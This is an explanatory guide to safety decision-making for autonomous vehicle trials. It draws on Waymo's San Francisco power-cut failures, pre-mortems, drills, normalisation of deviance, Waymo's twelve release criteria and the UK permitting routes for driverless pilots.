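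This kind of system can fail suddenly. Suppose the ten-car company has removed its safety drivers and employs one remote assistant, who takes a minute to answer each request. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, so the assistant is busy for ten minutes in every hour. In a power cut, each car reaches a dark signal after every five minutes of driving and has to ask for help. The assistant can answer only one request per car every ten minutes, so each car drives for five of those minutes and stands at a junction for the other five.

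On average, half the fleet is now blocking junctions, although neither the cars nor the assistant has made a mistake. A second assistant would remove most of the waiting, but would look like a waste of money on normal days.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for real companies. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often their assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

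The hotline should have been the backup when a car got stuck, but according to SFCTA, the surge in requests for remote assistance also delayed answers to the hotline. A single surge could therefore cause both of the company's safeguards to fail on the same evening.

Other assumptions delayed Waymo's decision to pause. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic.

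There had been a warning about the hotline. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same queue of requests in the next power cut. But it removes a human check that Waymo once thought necessary, so the company needs evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without it. The 7,000 crossings in December are only partial evidence, because assistants had confirmed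 some of them.

At the hearing, a Waymo representative conceded that the company "did not perform well" in its communication with the city, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing urgent problems. It declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

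California's rules now set time limits that a company can test itself against. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV did not present these rules as a response to the power cut. Before approving Waymo's expansion in August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams and procedures, but the approval letter does not mention any drill to test them.

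The same belief about stopping can be wrong for other reasons. In March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, in Fortune). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Waymo's fix for dark signals did not help with floods. In November 2026, several of its cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Within a week it had agreed to pause again before the next storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing early is probably more useful than the signal fix, because the company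 doesn't have to predict exactly how its cars will get stuck.

### An assumption register

An assumption register is a list of these beliefs, written so that somebody can find out whether each one is false. Suppose the ten-car trial starts on 1 March with two people in each car. Three rows might look like this:

| Statement | What depends on it | Indicator | Threshold for action | Owner | Expiry date |
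|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped car is a safe car | The company has no recovery truck on call | Time from each unplanned stop in a traffic lane until the lane is clear | Over 60 seconds, or over 15 at the ambulance entrance | Head of safety | 31 May, or earlier if the safety drivers leave |
| Safety drivers report their near misses | Supervisors watch only 5% of the footage | Share of near misses in a random sample of footage that drivers had already reported | Below 80% | A board member outside management | 30 April |
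| No crashes means low risk | The plan to drop the second operator in June | Injury crashes that safety drivers prevented, according to simulation | One | Head of safety | The next software release |

The trial manager shouldn't be responsible for the first row, because he would have to find the money for a recovery truck. A board member is responsible for the second row because drivers may be keeping quiet for fear of their managers.

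The indicator for near misses can also show how many go unreported. Suppose reviewers find 12 near misses in the sampled footage, and drivers had reported only 3 of them, or 25%. If drivers reported 15 near misses in total that month, the true number may be about 60.

The third row's threshold is one prevented injury crash. One in 50,000 miles would put the ADS alone at five times the illustrative human rate, which is reason enough to stop treating the clean record as proof of safety.

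When a row expires, the company needs new evidence to keep relying on the belief. It has to hire the truck, watch more footage or keep the second operator. A row can also expire when the fleet reaches a certain size. If Waymo had set a limit of, say, 200 cars in one city for its confirmation checks, somebody would have had to reconsider them long before 829 cars were caught in the same power cut.

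### Pre-mortems

A pre-mortem can help managers find beliefs to put in the register. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting in which people assume the project has already failed and try to explain why. They write down their reasons alone, then take turns reading one out, starting with the project manager. The exercise is meant to let people raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

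At the ten-car company, the head of safety could begin by saying, "It is June, and one of our cars has just kept an ambulance out of the hospital for 40 minutes." A safety driver might write that nobody has shown her how to move the car after a steering fault. Someone in the control room might write that calls to the phone number on the car's door go to voicemail after six.

The evidence for pre-mortems is encouraging but limited. *The premortem* by Collins describes a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's article nevertheless describes the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*, so readers who know only that article will think the method has better support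 than it does.

In a later experiment that did assess quality, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan for adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming, and an expert panel scored the results. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

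Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, tested whether pre-mortems improve what people do afterwards. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, using a pre-mortem for half the exercises and a standard military method for the rest. They committed fewer fouls with the pre-mortem and took no longer. The advantage was less clear when Peabody compared pre-mortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. In one experiment, the number of reasons people gave did not differ significantly, but in another they gave more with the pre-mortem.

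In an experiment with 53 students, *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that pre-mortems also make people less confident in a plan. Lower confidence is useful only if they were overconfident before. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between working in groups and working alone, so a small company could perhaps collect answers by email.

These experiments used students, cadets and invented plans. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 real pre-mortems from the Savannah River Site and judged the technique very effective, but its members were assessing a method they already used and liked. None of this work measured whether pre-mortems prevent accidents.

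Written answers can also cause trouble. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used pre-mortems in the US government, warn that the results may leak and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. They therefore kept no written record. A vehicle company could discard the individual answers, but it should keep the beliefs added to the register so that someone can test them.

### Drills, fault injection and red teams

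A pre-mortem produces guesses about what might go wrong, and a drill can show whether they are right. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency as a facilitator adds complications, such as a power failure at five o'clock, a lost internet connection in the control room at ten past, and a fire engine that needs to get through at quarter past. In a live drill, people carry out the response, so a manager who planned to phone the control room finds out whether anybody answers.

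SFMTA asked California's regulators to make companies test their emergency plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where an agency requests it, on the road. It wants the requirements to grow with the size of the fleet.

The ten-car company can begin by calling its own emergency number at random times, including 3 am, and checking whether somebody answers within California's 30-second limit. If somebody answered all 60 of 60 calls in time, the rule of three would rule out a failure rate above 5%, and the calls would cost almost nothing. The company also needs to make several calls at once, because 60 calls made one at a time would not have revealed the problem that San Francisco's dispatchers had.

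**Fault injection** means deliberately breaking part of a system to see what happens. Engineers can disconnect a sensor, delay the network or, in simulation, turn off every traffic light in the district. Jha and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a statistical model to choose which faults to introduce into two automated driving systems. They found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, whereas several weeks of random fault injection found none. So a company that injects faults at random and finds nothing may have learned very little.

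A **red team** is a group that tries to make the system fail. The ten-car company could ask its red team to make a car block the ambulance entrance without breaking the law or touching the software. Protesters in San Francisco did something similar in 2023, when they disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The evidence that red teams work comes mostly from individual successes, so a company can't infer much from a team that finds nothing, especially if managers chose its members and set its limits.

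### Anonymous reporting

The belief that staff will speak up is difficult to test by asking staff. Uber relied on this belief before the Tempe crash.

A small number of reports can mean that there are few problems or that people are afraid to mention them. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected well-led hospital nursing teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs than other teams. Her research, published in 1996, found that they had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to admit mistakes. A manager who rewards low numbers could therefore be rewarding people for not reporting problems.

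Anonymity encourages reporting, but it is hard to provide in a company with 20 safety drivers. Perhaps only four people could have written a report about phone use on Tuesday's night shift. The company could have an outside organisation receive the reports, remove the dates and pass them on in batches, except for urgent ones. The company should also publish what it did about each report, because people soon stop reporting if nothing happens.

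### Normalisation of deviance

A company can set thresholds for its indicators and still get used to exceeding them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this **normalisation of deviance** in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle disaster of January 1986. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped past rubber seals called O-rings in a joint of a booster rocket.

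Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to their schedule. The engineers' design did not allow for hot gas damaging the O-rings, but they found such damage after a flight in 1981. They studied it and concluded that enough margin remained, and flights continued. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, they came to consider that damage normal and judged the next case against it. By 1986, a series of individually reasonable decisions had led them to accept damage that they would have rejected at the start.

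On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying in the unusual cold. Their evidence looked weak, partly because the discussion concentrated on flights with O-ring damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on all 4 flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

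NASA had promised frequent flights, and Vaughan thought everyone was so used to schedule pressure that they took it for granted when they judged technical risks. She did not think that deadlines had made them consciously trade safety for speed.

The same thing could happen to the first row of the ten-car company's register. In March, a car blocks a lane for 75 seconds, which is over the 60-second threshold, but nobody is in a hurry to get past. Fixing the software would take two weeks and investors are visiting in April, so the trial manager proposes raising the threshold to 90 seconds. In April, a car takes 100 seconds, and the company raises the threshold to 120. It has now doubled its limit, although nobody proposed doubling it. Each time, people could easily see how a delay would affect the trial, but they had to imagine an ambulance stuck behind the car.

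The company can make this harder by comparing every result with the original 60-second threshold as well as the current one. Any change to the threshold should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for the schedule, and "nobody was hurt" should not count as a reason to change it.

Waymo's hotline trouble in June 2025 and again in December fits this pattern, but the public accounts don't show how its managers interpreted the June episode. They may have come to accept slow answers or never heard about them.

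### Surveys and the problem of hindsight

Investigators often blame accidents on a poor **safety culture**, meaning an organisation's shared habits and beliefs about safety. Critics object that this is circular, because the accident being explained is also the main evidence that the culture was poor. If nothing had gone wrong, the same habits might have seemed efficient.

Hindsight makes this worse. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes how people who know the outcome of an event can't recapture the uncertainty they felt before it. The evidence from the San Francisco case is open to the same bias. Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable" the day after the power cut, in a post that Smart Cities Dive quoted. The city described the June hotline calls in a February 2026 filing, when everyone knew why they mattered. Nobody has published a list of the warnings that weren't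 followed by a failure.

The best way to rule out hindsight as an explanation is to measure safety culture before counting accidents. Companies usually measure it with anonymous surveys, which ask staff how far they agree with statements such as "my supervisor would support me if I stopped a run". For a study published in 2000, Dov Zohar surveyed 53 groups of factory workers, then counted minor injuries over the next five months. Groups that thought their supervisors took safety seriously had fewer injuries.

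But *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010), a review of many such studies, partly supports the critics. It found that past injuries predicted an organisation's survey scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. A good score may therefore partly reflect the fact that nobody has been hurt yet. This is a serious limitation for a vehicle trial, which will probably start with no injuries.

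With 20 safety drivers, the ten-car company can't learn much from an average score, so it should look for disagreement. If 17 drivers say they could stop a run and three say they couldn't, the company needs to find out whether those three work the same night shift, without identifying them. If they do, it can predict in writing that this shift will have the most unreported near misses, then check the prediction against the footage.

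## Deciding whether to proceed, and on what conditions

The ten-car company plans to start its trial on 1 March. By late February it has a reviewed safety case, test results and an assumption register, and the chief executive has to decide whether the cars go out. If she sees only the trial manager's summary, she has to rely on the trial manager's judgement of the evidence.

### The decision pack

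The company should give her a pack short enough to read before the meeting, containing:

- the decision in one sentence, with the software version, streets, hours, number of cars and maximum mileage
- every acceptance criterion, with the limit the company set before testing next to the result
- the reviewer's open findings, and any changes to the safety case since the review
- the assumptions that expire during the trial
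- the proposed conditions, and the events that would end the approval early

Any missed criterion should appear on the first page. According to Koopman (2024), companies could earn more public trust by, among other things, stating release criteria in advance and tracking the metrics.

The engineer who ran each test should present the result, because doubts tend to disappear as other people summarise it. The trial manager presents the operating plan and asks to start. The head of safety makes a recommendation, but she also owns the safety case, so the outside reviewer should speak to the chief executive directly. The chief executive decides, and somebody writes down, the same day, the decision, the reasons and any disagreement.

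According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo decides again whether to proceed when there is new software, a major hardware change, a new operating mode such as removing the safety driver, or a significant expansion of the ODD. If the ten-car company held a full meeting for every monthly release, the meetings could become a formality. The head of safety can instead approve routine releases and refer any that miss a criterion to the chief executive.

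### Waymo's twelve criteria

The 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues describes how Waymo decides whether a release is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, no self-driving company had published this much detail about its safety processes before. The table groups the paper's twelve criteria by subject.

| Subject | Criteria | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards, assessed possible attacks and tested the requirements |
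| Crashes | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; high-severity assessment; vulnerable road users | How the ADS compares with human benchmarks, and how it behaves where people could be badly hurt |
| Conduct in traffic | Rules of the road; impeded progress | How often the cars break traffic rules, stop improperly or get stranded |
| Known and new problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Whether staff have dealt with software bugs and other risks, and can act on new ones |

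The four crash criteria are designed to overlap. Collision avoidance testing compares the ADS with a benchmark such as Waymo's model of an attentive driver. Predicted collision risk is a rate per million miles at each severity level, which Waymo estimates from real and simulated crashes and near misses. For the high-severity assessment, engineers also track how often they still find new situations that could cause serious injury.

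The criterion for vulnerable road users draws on all the others. Staff collect notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, then judge how the ADS behaves around these road users. A good overall crash rate therefore doesn't show that the ADS is safe enough for people outside the car.

Waymo sets target rates for impeded progress, which includes improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to recover. These targets partly address the assumption that a stopped car is a safe car. But a fleet could meet an average target for the year and still have hundreds of cars stop on one evening, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

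Some criteria measure whether people have done their work. Under risk management, for example, any risk that remains above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline, and somebody has to review and approve it. Waymo needs criteria like this because a security weakness that nobody has exploited yet doesn't affect the crash rate.

Waymo often introduces a new criterion for information only and may later make it a formal part of the decision. Separate reviews check whether Waymo's operations and incident staff can support what the new software allows, such as driving on freeways.

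### Who recommends and who decides

Favarò and colleagues describe three tiers of people:

| Tier | Before the evaluation | When the release is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Method owners, one for each criterion | Recommend targets | Write a report on the release and present it |
| Steering committee of senior technical and management staff | Reviews the targets and proposes guidance on them | Considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation |
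| Safety Board | Approves the targets, with or without changes | Approves the release and sets its conditions |

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, so a method owner can't quietly choose a target to fit the result. Senior leaders can also question the technical experts, so they don't have to rely on the committee's summary.

The Safety Board approves both the targets and the release, which is a weakness because members who want a launch in March could agree to an easy target in January. Waymo's independent assurance staff may object, but the paper does not describe them as having the power to stop a release.

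The ten-car company is too small for three committees. Its test engineers can act as method owners, the head of safety can make the recommendation, and the chief executive can decide. The board member who already checks near-miss reporting could approve the targets, to avoid Waymo's weakness.

### Judgement or a single score

Waymo's Safety Board compares each of the twelve results with its target and reaches an overall judgement, rather than adding the results together. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different sources of harm into one fully quantitative figure. For instance, a predicted crash rate and the percentage of hazard analyses that engineers have completed have no common unit. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although the paper says that single events have blocked whole deployments in the past.

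The company could instead require a release to pass every criterion, but test results vary by chance. Suppose a release is good enough on all twelve, and each test has a 5% chance of failing it through bad luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A strict rule would reject nearly half of all acceptable releases. If the board uses judgement instead, it can recognise when a failure is due to chance, but it can also mistake a real problem for chance.

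The ten-car company could make a few criteria absolute, such as the brake pedal always overriding the ADS, and allow judgement on the rest if somebody writes down the reason. This would be close to Koopman and Widen's view that a vehicle has to satisfy several criteria at once.

Zoox (2026) describes a "safety clearance" before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations. Engineers estimate the risk from the driving software, the vehicle and the operations, including mistakes by remote staff. They combine these estimates into predicted miles per collision, injury and death, which have to meet the company's targets. "We add all the risk up," Zoox vice president Qi Hommes said in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Waymo considers this kind of combined estimate unachievable.

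Adding up risks makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad total, but it can hide a problem in one component. Suppose the driving software causes 2 injuries per million miles, the vehicle 0.3 and operations 0.2. The total is 2.5, or one injury every 400,000 miles. If the risk from operations doubles, the total rises to 2.7, or one injury every 370,000 miles or so, which would still meet a target of no more than one every 350,000 miles.

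Zoox acknowledges that its combined figure doesn't adequately cover rare situations, so it also requires the robotaxi to do at least as well as a normal human driver in separate, simulated collision avoidance tests. Three weeks before publishing its framework, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because of one rare situation, in which a robotaxi failed to detect heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026).

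Two lorry companies publish a percentage that measures how complete their safety case is. Aurora's *1Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes a weighted version called the Autonomy Readiness Measure. Aurora had reached 97% by the end of October 2024 but said it would not launch driverless lorries until it had closed the safety case, and the last 3% took until 2025. A high percentage suggests that little work remains, but the remaining claims may be the hardest to support.

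Kodiak AI (2026) reported that its safety case was 93% complete at the end of August 2026, up from 84% in February. It expected to finish the safety case and launch long-haul driverless lorries by the end of the year. It would finish in mid-December if it kept up August's pace of two points a month, but not until January at its average pace since February. Its managers could therefore come under pressure in December to call claims complete before they are.

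Aurora's decision process resembles Waymo's. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that process owners review the evidence and a Safety Review Board of senior leaders makes a "holistic" judgement. The board can ask for more work before it signs off. If the system fails a safety requirement, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk, or have the board accept it. Aurora also considers business and legal risks. A company that does this should record those reasons separately from the safety reasons, so that a reader can tell whether it accepted a risk because the risk was small or to meet a customer's deadline.

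### Approval as a set of conditions

Waymo's Safety Board decides whether and how a release goes out. Favarò and colleagues describe four controls the board can use to limit the remaining risk.

The board can leave part of the ODD out of the approval. For example, if there is little evidence about dense fog, it can approve the release for clear weather and light fog only. Permissions can also differ between places. Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas before it suspended freeway rides in November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

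The company can also phase the rollout, giving the new software to part of the fleet first so staff can compare its performance with their predictions. This works better for a large fleet. Suppose safety drivers in the ten-car trial normally take over once every 200 miles, and a faulty release doubles that rate. If two cars try the release for five days and drive 800 miles in total, the expected number of takeovers is 4 with sound software and 8 with the faulty release. If the company stops the rollout at 8 or more, it has only a 55% chance of catching the fault and a 5% chance of stopping sound software. The small first stage still limits how many people the fault can endanger.

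The board also sets a maximum mileage for the whole fleet, such as the ten-car company's 50,000-mile cap, and divides it between cities. The same rule about rain may be riskier in a city where rainfall is heavier or less predictable. Suppose a company has 100,000 miles to allocate and expects 2 injury crashes per million miles in one city and 6 in another. It would expect 0.4 injury crashes if it split the miles evenly, and 0.28 if it drove 80% of them in the safer city.

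However, the company will then learn less about the city where it most needs evidence. Its average crash rate will also improve even though the software hasn't. Managers should therefore compare software releases within each city.

### Criticisms of Waymo's process

Favarò and colleagues publish no targets. They say that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with a human benchmark, but not how much lower the rate has to be. They argue that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, after a more precise discussion of which metrics to use, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers on how the company sets some targets. This explains why there is no common standard, but not why Waymo can't publish its own numbers. Zoox is no more open about its targets. It aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web points out that it publishes neither its definition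 of "significantly" nor its fleet's current figure.

Waymo also sets its own tests and judges the results. Axios reported that the United States has no federal performance standards for automated vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. One of Koopman's ethical concerns is that independent technical oversight isn't required. The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) lists questions for regulators and the public to ask, because most people affected by these vehicles can't fully check what companies claim.

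The paper's main safeguards are targets set in advance, internal assurance staff and a comparison of predictions with later performance. Only the comparison can show that an approval was wrong, and it happens after the cars are on the road. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways. Because the paper describing the safeguards gives no results for any release, an outsider can't use it to work out whether Waymo's tests missed the problem with construction zones or its managers accepted a weak result.

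An overall judgement can hide weak results. Waymo's separate criteria for pedestrians and severe crashes help prevent this, because each has an owner who must report on it. But strong results can still offset weak ones within a criterion. Waymo grades collision avoidance by groups of scenarios, so an ADS that beats the benchmark in six scenarios and does worse in two might still pass. If the two worse results both involve children near parked vans, they are what Koopman calls a risk "hot spot", a pattern of incidents with something in common. The board would need to see the results for individual scenarios to notice it.

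Favarò and colleagues expect their twelve criteria to change. They do not consider the criteria sufficient to establish safety, because the criteria also depend on tools, staff and safety management that the paper does not cover. A company that copied the list without that support would have little reason to trust its staff's assessments against the criteria.

### How nine practitioners judge that testing is sufficient

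Published processes describe how companies say they make these decisions, but interviews can reveal more about daily practice. In their July 2026 interviews with nine testing specialists, Song and colleagues also asked how people decide they have tested enough.

None of the nine described a universal threshold. One compared results with requirements set before testing began. Two decided whether they needed more tests by measuring performance and coverage. Both also looked for a point at which they had enough driving data and the system kept behaving as expected. One of these two described releasing software in stages with mileage targets. Another of the nine treated certification tests as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard.

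Two practitioners said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear how much was enough. Experience can help, since an engineer who has seen a braking fault before may recognise a similar one from two odd results. But a reviewer can't check an engineer's feeling that the system is ready, so the engineer should write down what that feeling is based on.

Two others said that time and resources affected how much testing they did. Shortages of time or equipment could reduce the range of tests or force a team to accept known limitations. In a decision pack, "we tested 40 night scenarios" can sound like a deliberate choice even if the team planned 100 and lost access to the track. The pack should include both the planned and completed numbers.

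One practitioner used a structured safety argument but still found it hard to define "safe enough" in its top-level claim, partly because the definition may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement. Song and colleagues found no generally effective solution.

The study can't show how common these practices are. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts and relied on interviews of about an hour, without observing their work or inspecting test records. None of the interviewees was based in the United States, where Waymo, Zoox and Aurora operate. Most were engineers, testers or researchers, who may not see how senior managers make the final decision. Later interviews produced fewer new themes, which suggests the researchers had heard the main ones from this group, but another group might have raised others.

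### A decision record for the ten cars

Suppose the ten-car company set nine criteria and met all but the one for safety drivers at night. In a surprise test at 20 mph on a dark track, a dummy moved into the car's path 25 metres ahead and the ADS did not brake. According to the stopping formula in the safety case, a driver had about 2 seconds to react. The criterion required all 20 drivers to stop in time, but only 17 did. All 20 had passed the same test in daylight.

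The record of the decision could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Start a supervised trial on 1 March with ten cars, day and night, for up to 50,000 miles |
| Evidence | Current safety case and software version; no serious review findings open |
| Criteria met | Eight of nine, including brake override and daylight takeovers |
| Criterion missed | All 20 safety drivers stop in time in the dark. Result: 17 |
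| What the result means | The true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38% (95% confidence interval) |
| Explanation offered | The trial manager says the track is darker than the district's streets. Nobody has measured the difference |
| Recommendation | Head of safety: approve for daylight only. Reviewer: agrees, if the software enforces the limit |
| Disagreement | The trial manager wants to include well-lit main roads at night |
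| Decision | Approve for daylight only. The chief executive accepts the remaining risk |
| Conditions | The ADS cannot switch on from 30 minutes before sunset until 30 minutes after sunrise, and safety drivers take over before the evening limit. Two people in each car. Two cars for the first two weeks, then ten. Approval ends after 10,000 miles |
| Early end | An injury crash; a takeover that simulation shows prevented one; a change to the software that the head of safety has not approved |
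| Evidence needed for night driving | Light measurements on the track and streets; a new surprise test in which all 20 drivers stop in time. One attempt, with every result reported |
| Responsible | Head of safety for the conditions; trial manager for the light measurements by 31 March |

The entry for disagreement may be useful. If the main roads measure much brighter than the track, the trial manager had a point, and the company can design a fairer test. If they don't, the company can no longer use his explanation as a reason to ignore the result.

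### Refuse, narrow or defer

The chief executive had three realistic choices. The table compares them over the next five weeks, which is about how long the approved 10,000 miles would take if each car drove 60 miles a day in daylight. The crash figures assume the cars are five times worse than human drivers, as in the earlier calculation.

| Outcome | Expected injury crashes | What the company learns | Main danger |
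|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the trial | 0 | Nothing about the district's traffic | Managers may present the next request as a new case and leave out the failed test |
| Approve for daylight only | 0.2 | How the cars and safety drivers perform by day | Darkness may not be why the drivers failed |
| Defer the whole trial for named evidence | 0 | Whether the drivers can pass at night | The company may repeat the test until they pass |

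Refusing the trial would be right if no condition could contain the fault. If the brake pedal sometimes failed to override the ADS, for example, the cars would be dangerous on every street and at every hour. The company would need to redesign the system and submit a new request that included the failed result.

A narrower approval makes sense only if it excludes the cause of the failure. The daylight results suggest that darkness was the problem, but if the drivers took the night test at the end of a long shift, they may have been slow because they were tired. They could be just as tired in daylight. The head of safety should check the times of the tests before she recommends the daylight limit. If tiredness is a plausible cause, she should retest the drivers at the end of a day shift or shorten their shifts.

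Deferring everything would be better if the company could get the missing evidence quickly, or if it couldn't separate day from night. The decision has to name the evidence, the pass mark and the number of attempts. If the true failure rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 drivers pass. That rises to 74% if the company can run the test three times and keep the best result, assuming the results are independent. Drivers who have learned to expect the dummy would pass even more easily.

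Given this missed criterion, approving only daylight driving is probably the best choice if the head of safety can rule out tiredness. It puts some people at risk, but it lets the company learn about the district without relying on drivers at night. Night driving would wait until the specified evidence is available.

The condition will be hardest to defend in late March. If the cars have driven for three weeks without an injury by then, the trial manager may ask to extend the hours into the evening. But the cars will have driven only in daylight, so their record is no evidence that the three drivers who failed in the dark would now stop in time.

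## Obtaining permission from regulators and local authorities

Once the chief executive has approved the daylight trial, the ten cars can go out on 1 March without any regulator's agreement. Britain requires permission only if the company later removes its safety drivers or carries paying passengers. A driverless taxi service would need approval from two national agencies and consent from the local authority that licenses taxis.

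### The code of practice for supervised trials

Before a supervised trial, the law requires a roadworthy car, insurance and a licensed person who is ready to take control. The Department for Transport also expects a safety case, trained safety drivers and data recorders under its code of practice, which isn't legally binding. Simon Connick, a deputy director of the government's self-driving unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), calls the code a "permissive, non-statutory framework" in a letter to the London Assembly, *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026). He adds that compliance with the code may count in legal proceedings after an incident, so a company that ignores it is taking a legal risk.

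The Department for Transport revised the code on 24 June 2026, the day after Connick's letter, but copies dated 30 November 2023 still circulate. The company should check the date on its copy, particularly before it writes rules for its safety drivers, because the revision changed the part about them. A separate code covers trials in which the vehicle or its operation needs an exemption from normal rules.

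Under the Department for Transport's 2023 code, companies should inform CCAV before any public trial. They should also talk to the police, the highway authority, landowners and the public, and agree emergency plans with the relevant authorities. In the ten-car trial, the council can then warn the company about roadworks, and the police can find out how to get a car's data after a crash. The company should also send CCAV the shortened, public version of its safety case. The code doesn't call for it to submit the full version for approval, so the trial could run for a year without any official reading the evidence about the three drivers who failed the night test.

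### Applying for a driverless pilot

To remove its safety drivers, the company has to persuade the government that the cars can drive themselves. It first discusses its plans with CCAV and two agencies. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) approves new vehicles and assesses whether the ADS can drive safely. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles passenger permits and monitors a service once it is running.

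Like any other new vehicle, each car normally needs its construction approved before it can be registered. This should be manageable because the ten cars are converted production models. The Department for Transport expects that a vehicle without a driver's seat or manual controls would probably fail, because the approval rules don't yet allow for such designs.

Next, the company applies for a Vehicle Special Order (VSO), a legal exemption for vehicles that can't comply with every rule on construction and use. A driverless car is likely to break the rule against leaving a vehicle unattended, for example. The company has to identify each rule it can't meet, explain why, and show what it will do instead to keep people safe.

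A successful VSO application also leads to a recommendation that the Secretary of State list the vehicle under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Secretary of State can list a vehicle only if it can safely and lawfully drive itself in at least some situations. Once a vehicle is listed, its insurer is liable for accidents it causes while driving itself.

To carry passengers, the company would also apply for an automated passenger services (APS) permit. The table shows what happens to each application if the service resembles a taxi or private hire car.

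| Permission | What the company submits | Who assesses it | Possible reasons for refusal | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSO and listing | Safety case, safety management system, and plans for remote assistance, maintenance, security and incidents | VCA, with DVSA assessing parts of the operation | Weak evidence that the car drives safely and lawfully, or that the operator can deal with problems | The government can revoke the VSO if the company breaks its conditions |
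| APS permit | Operating plan, passenger safety plan, accessibility plan and proof of funds | DVSA | Doubts about the company's conduct, finances or competence; unresolved concerns from the police, emergency services or traffic authorities; no local consent | DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw the permit |
| Local consent | The permit application | Taxi and private hire licensing authority | The law sets no criteria, but the authority must give written reasons | The authority has no formal role once the permit is granted |

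The VSO's conditions could be difficult for a company that releases software every month. The VCA decides case by case which changes the company must report before making them. The ten-car company should settle this early, because a new pedestrian detector will probably need advance notice while a new passenger screen may not. Separately, the permit becomes invalid if the company makes a change outside its agreed scope.

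According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), a permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will last about 12 to 18 months. Of the 137 respondents to the consultation question, 86 supported shorter initial permits. Some wanted a maximum of one year because the technology changes quickly.

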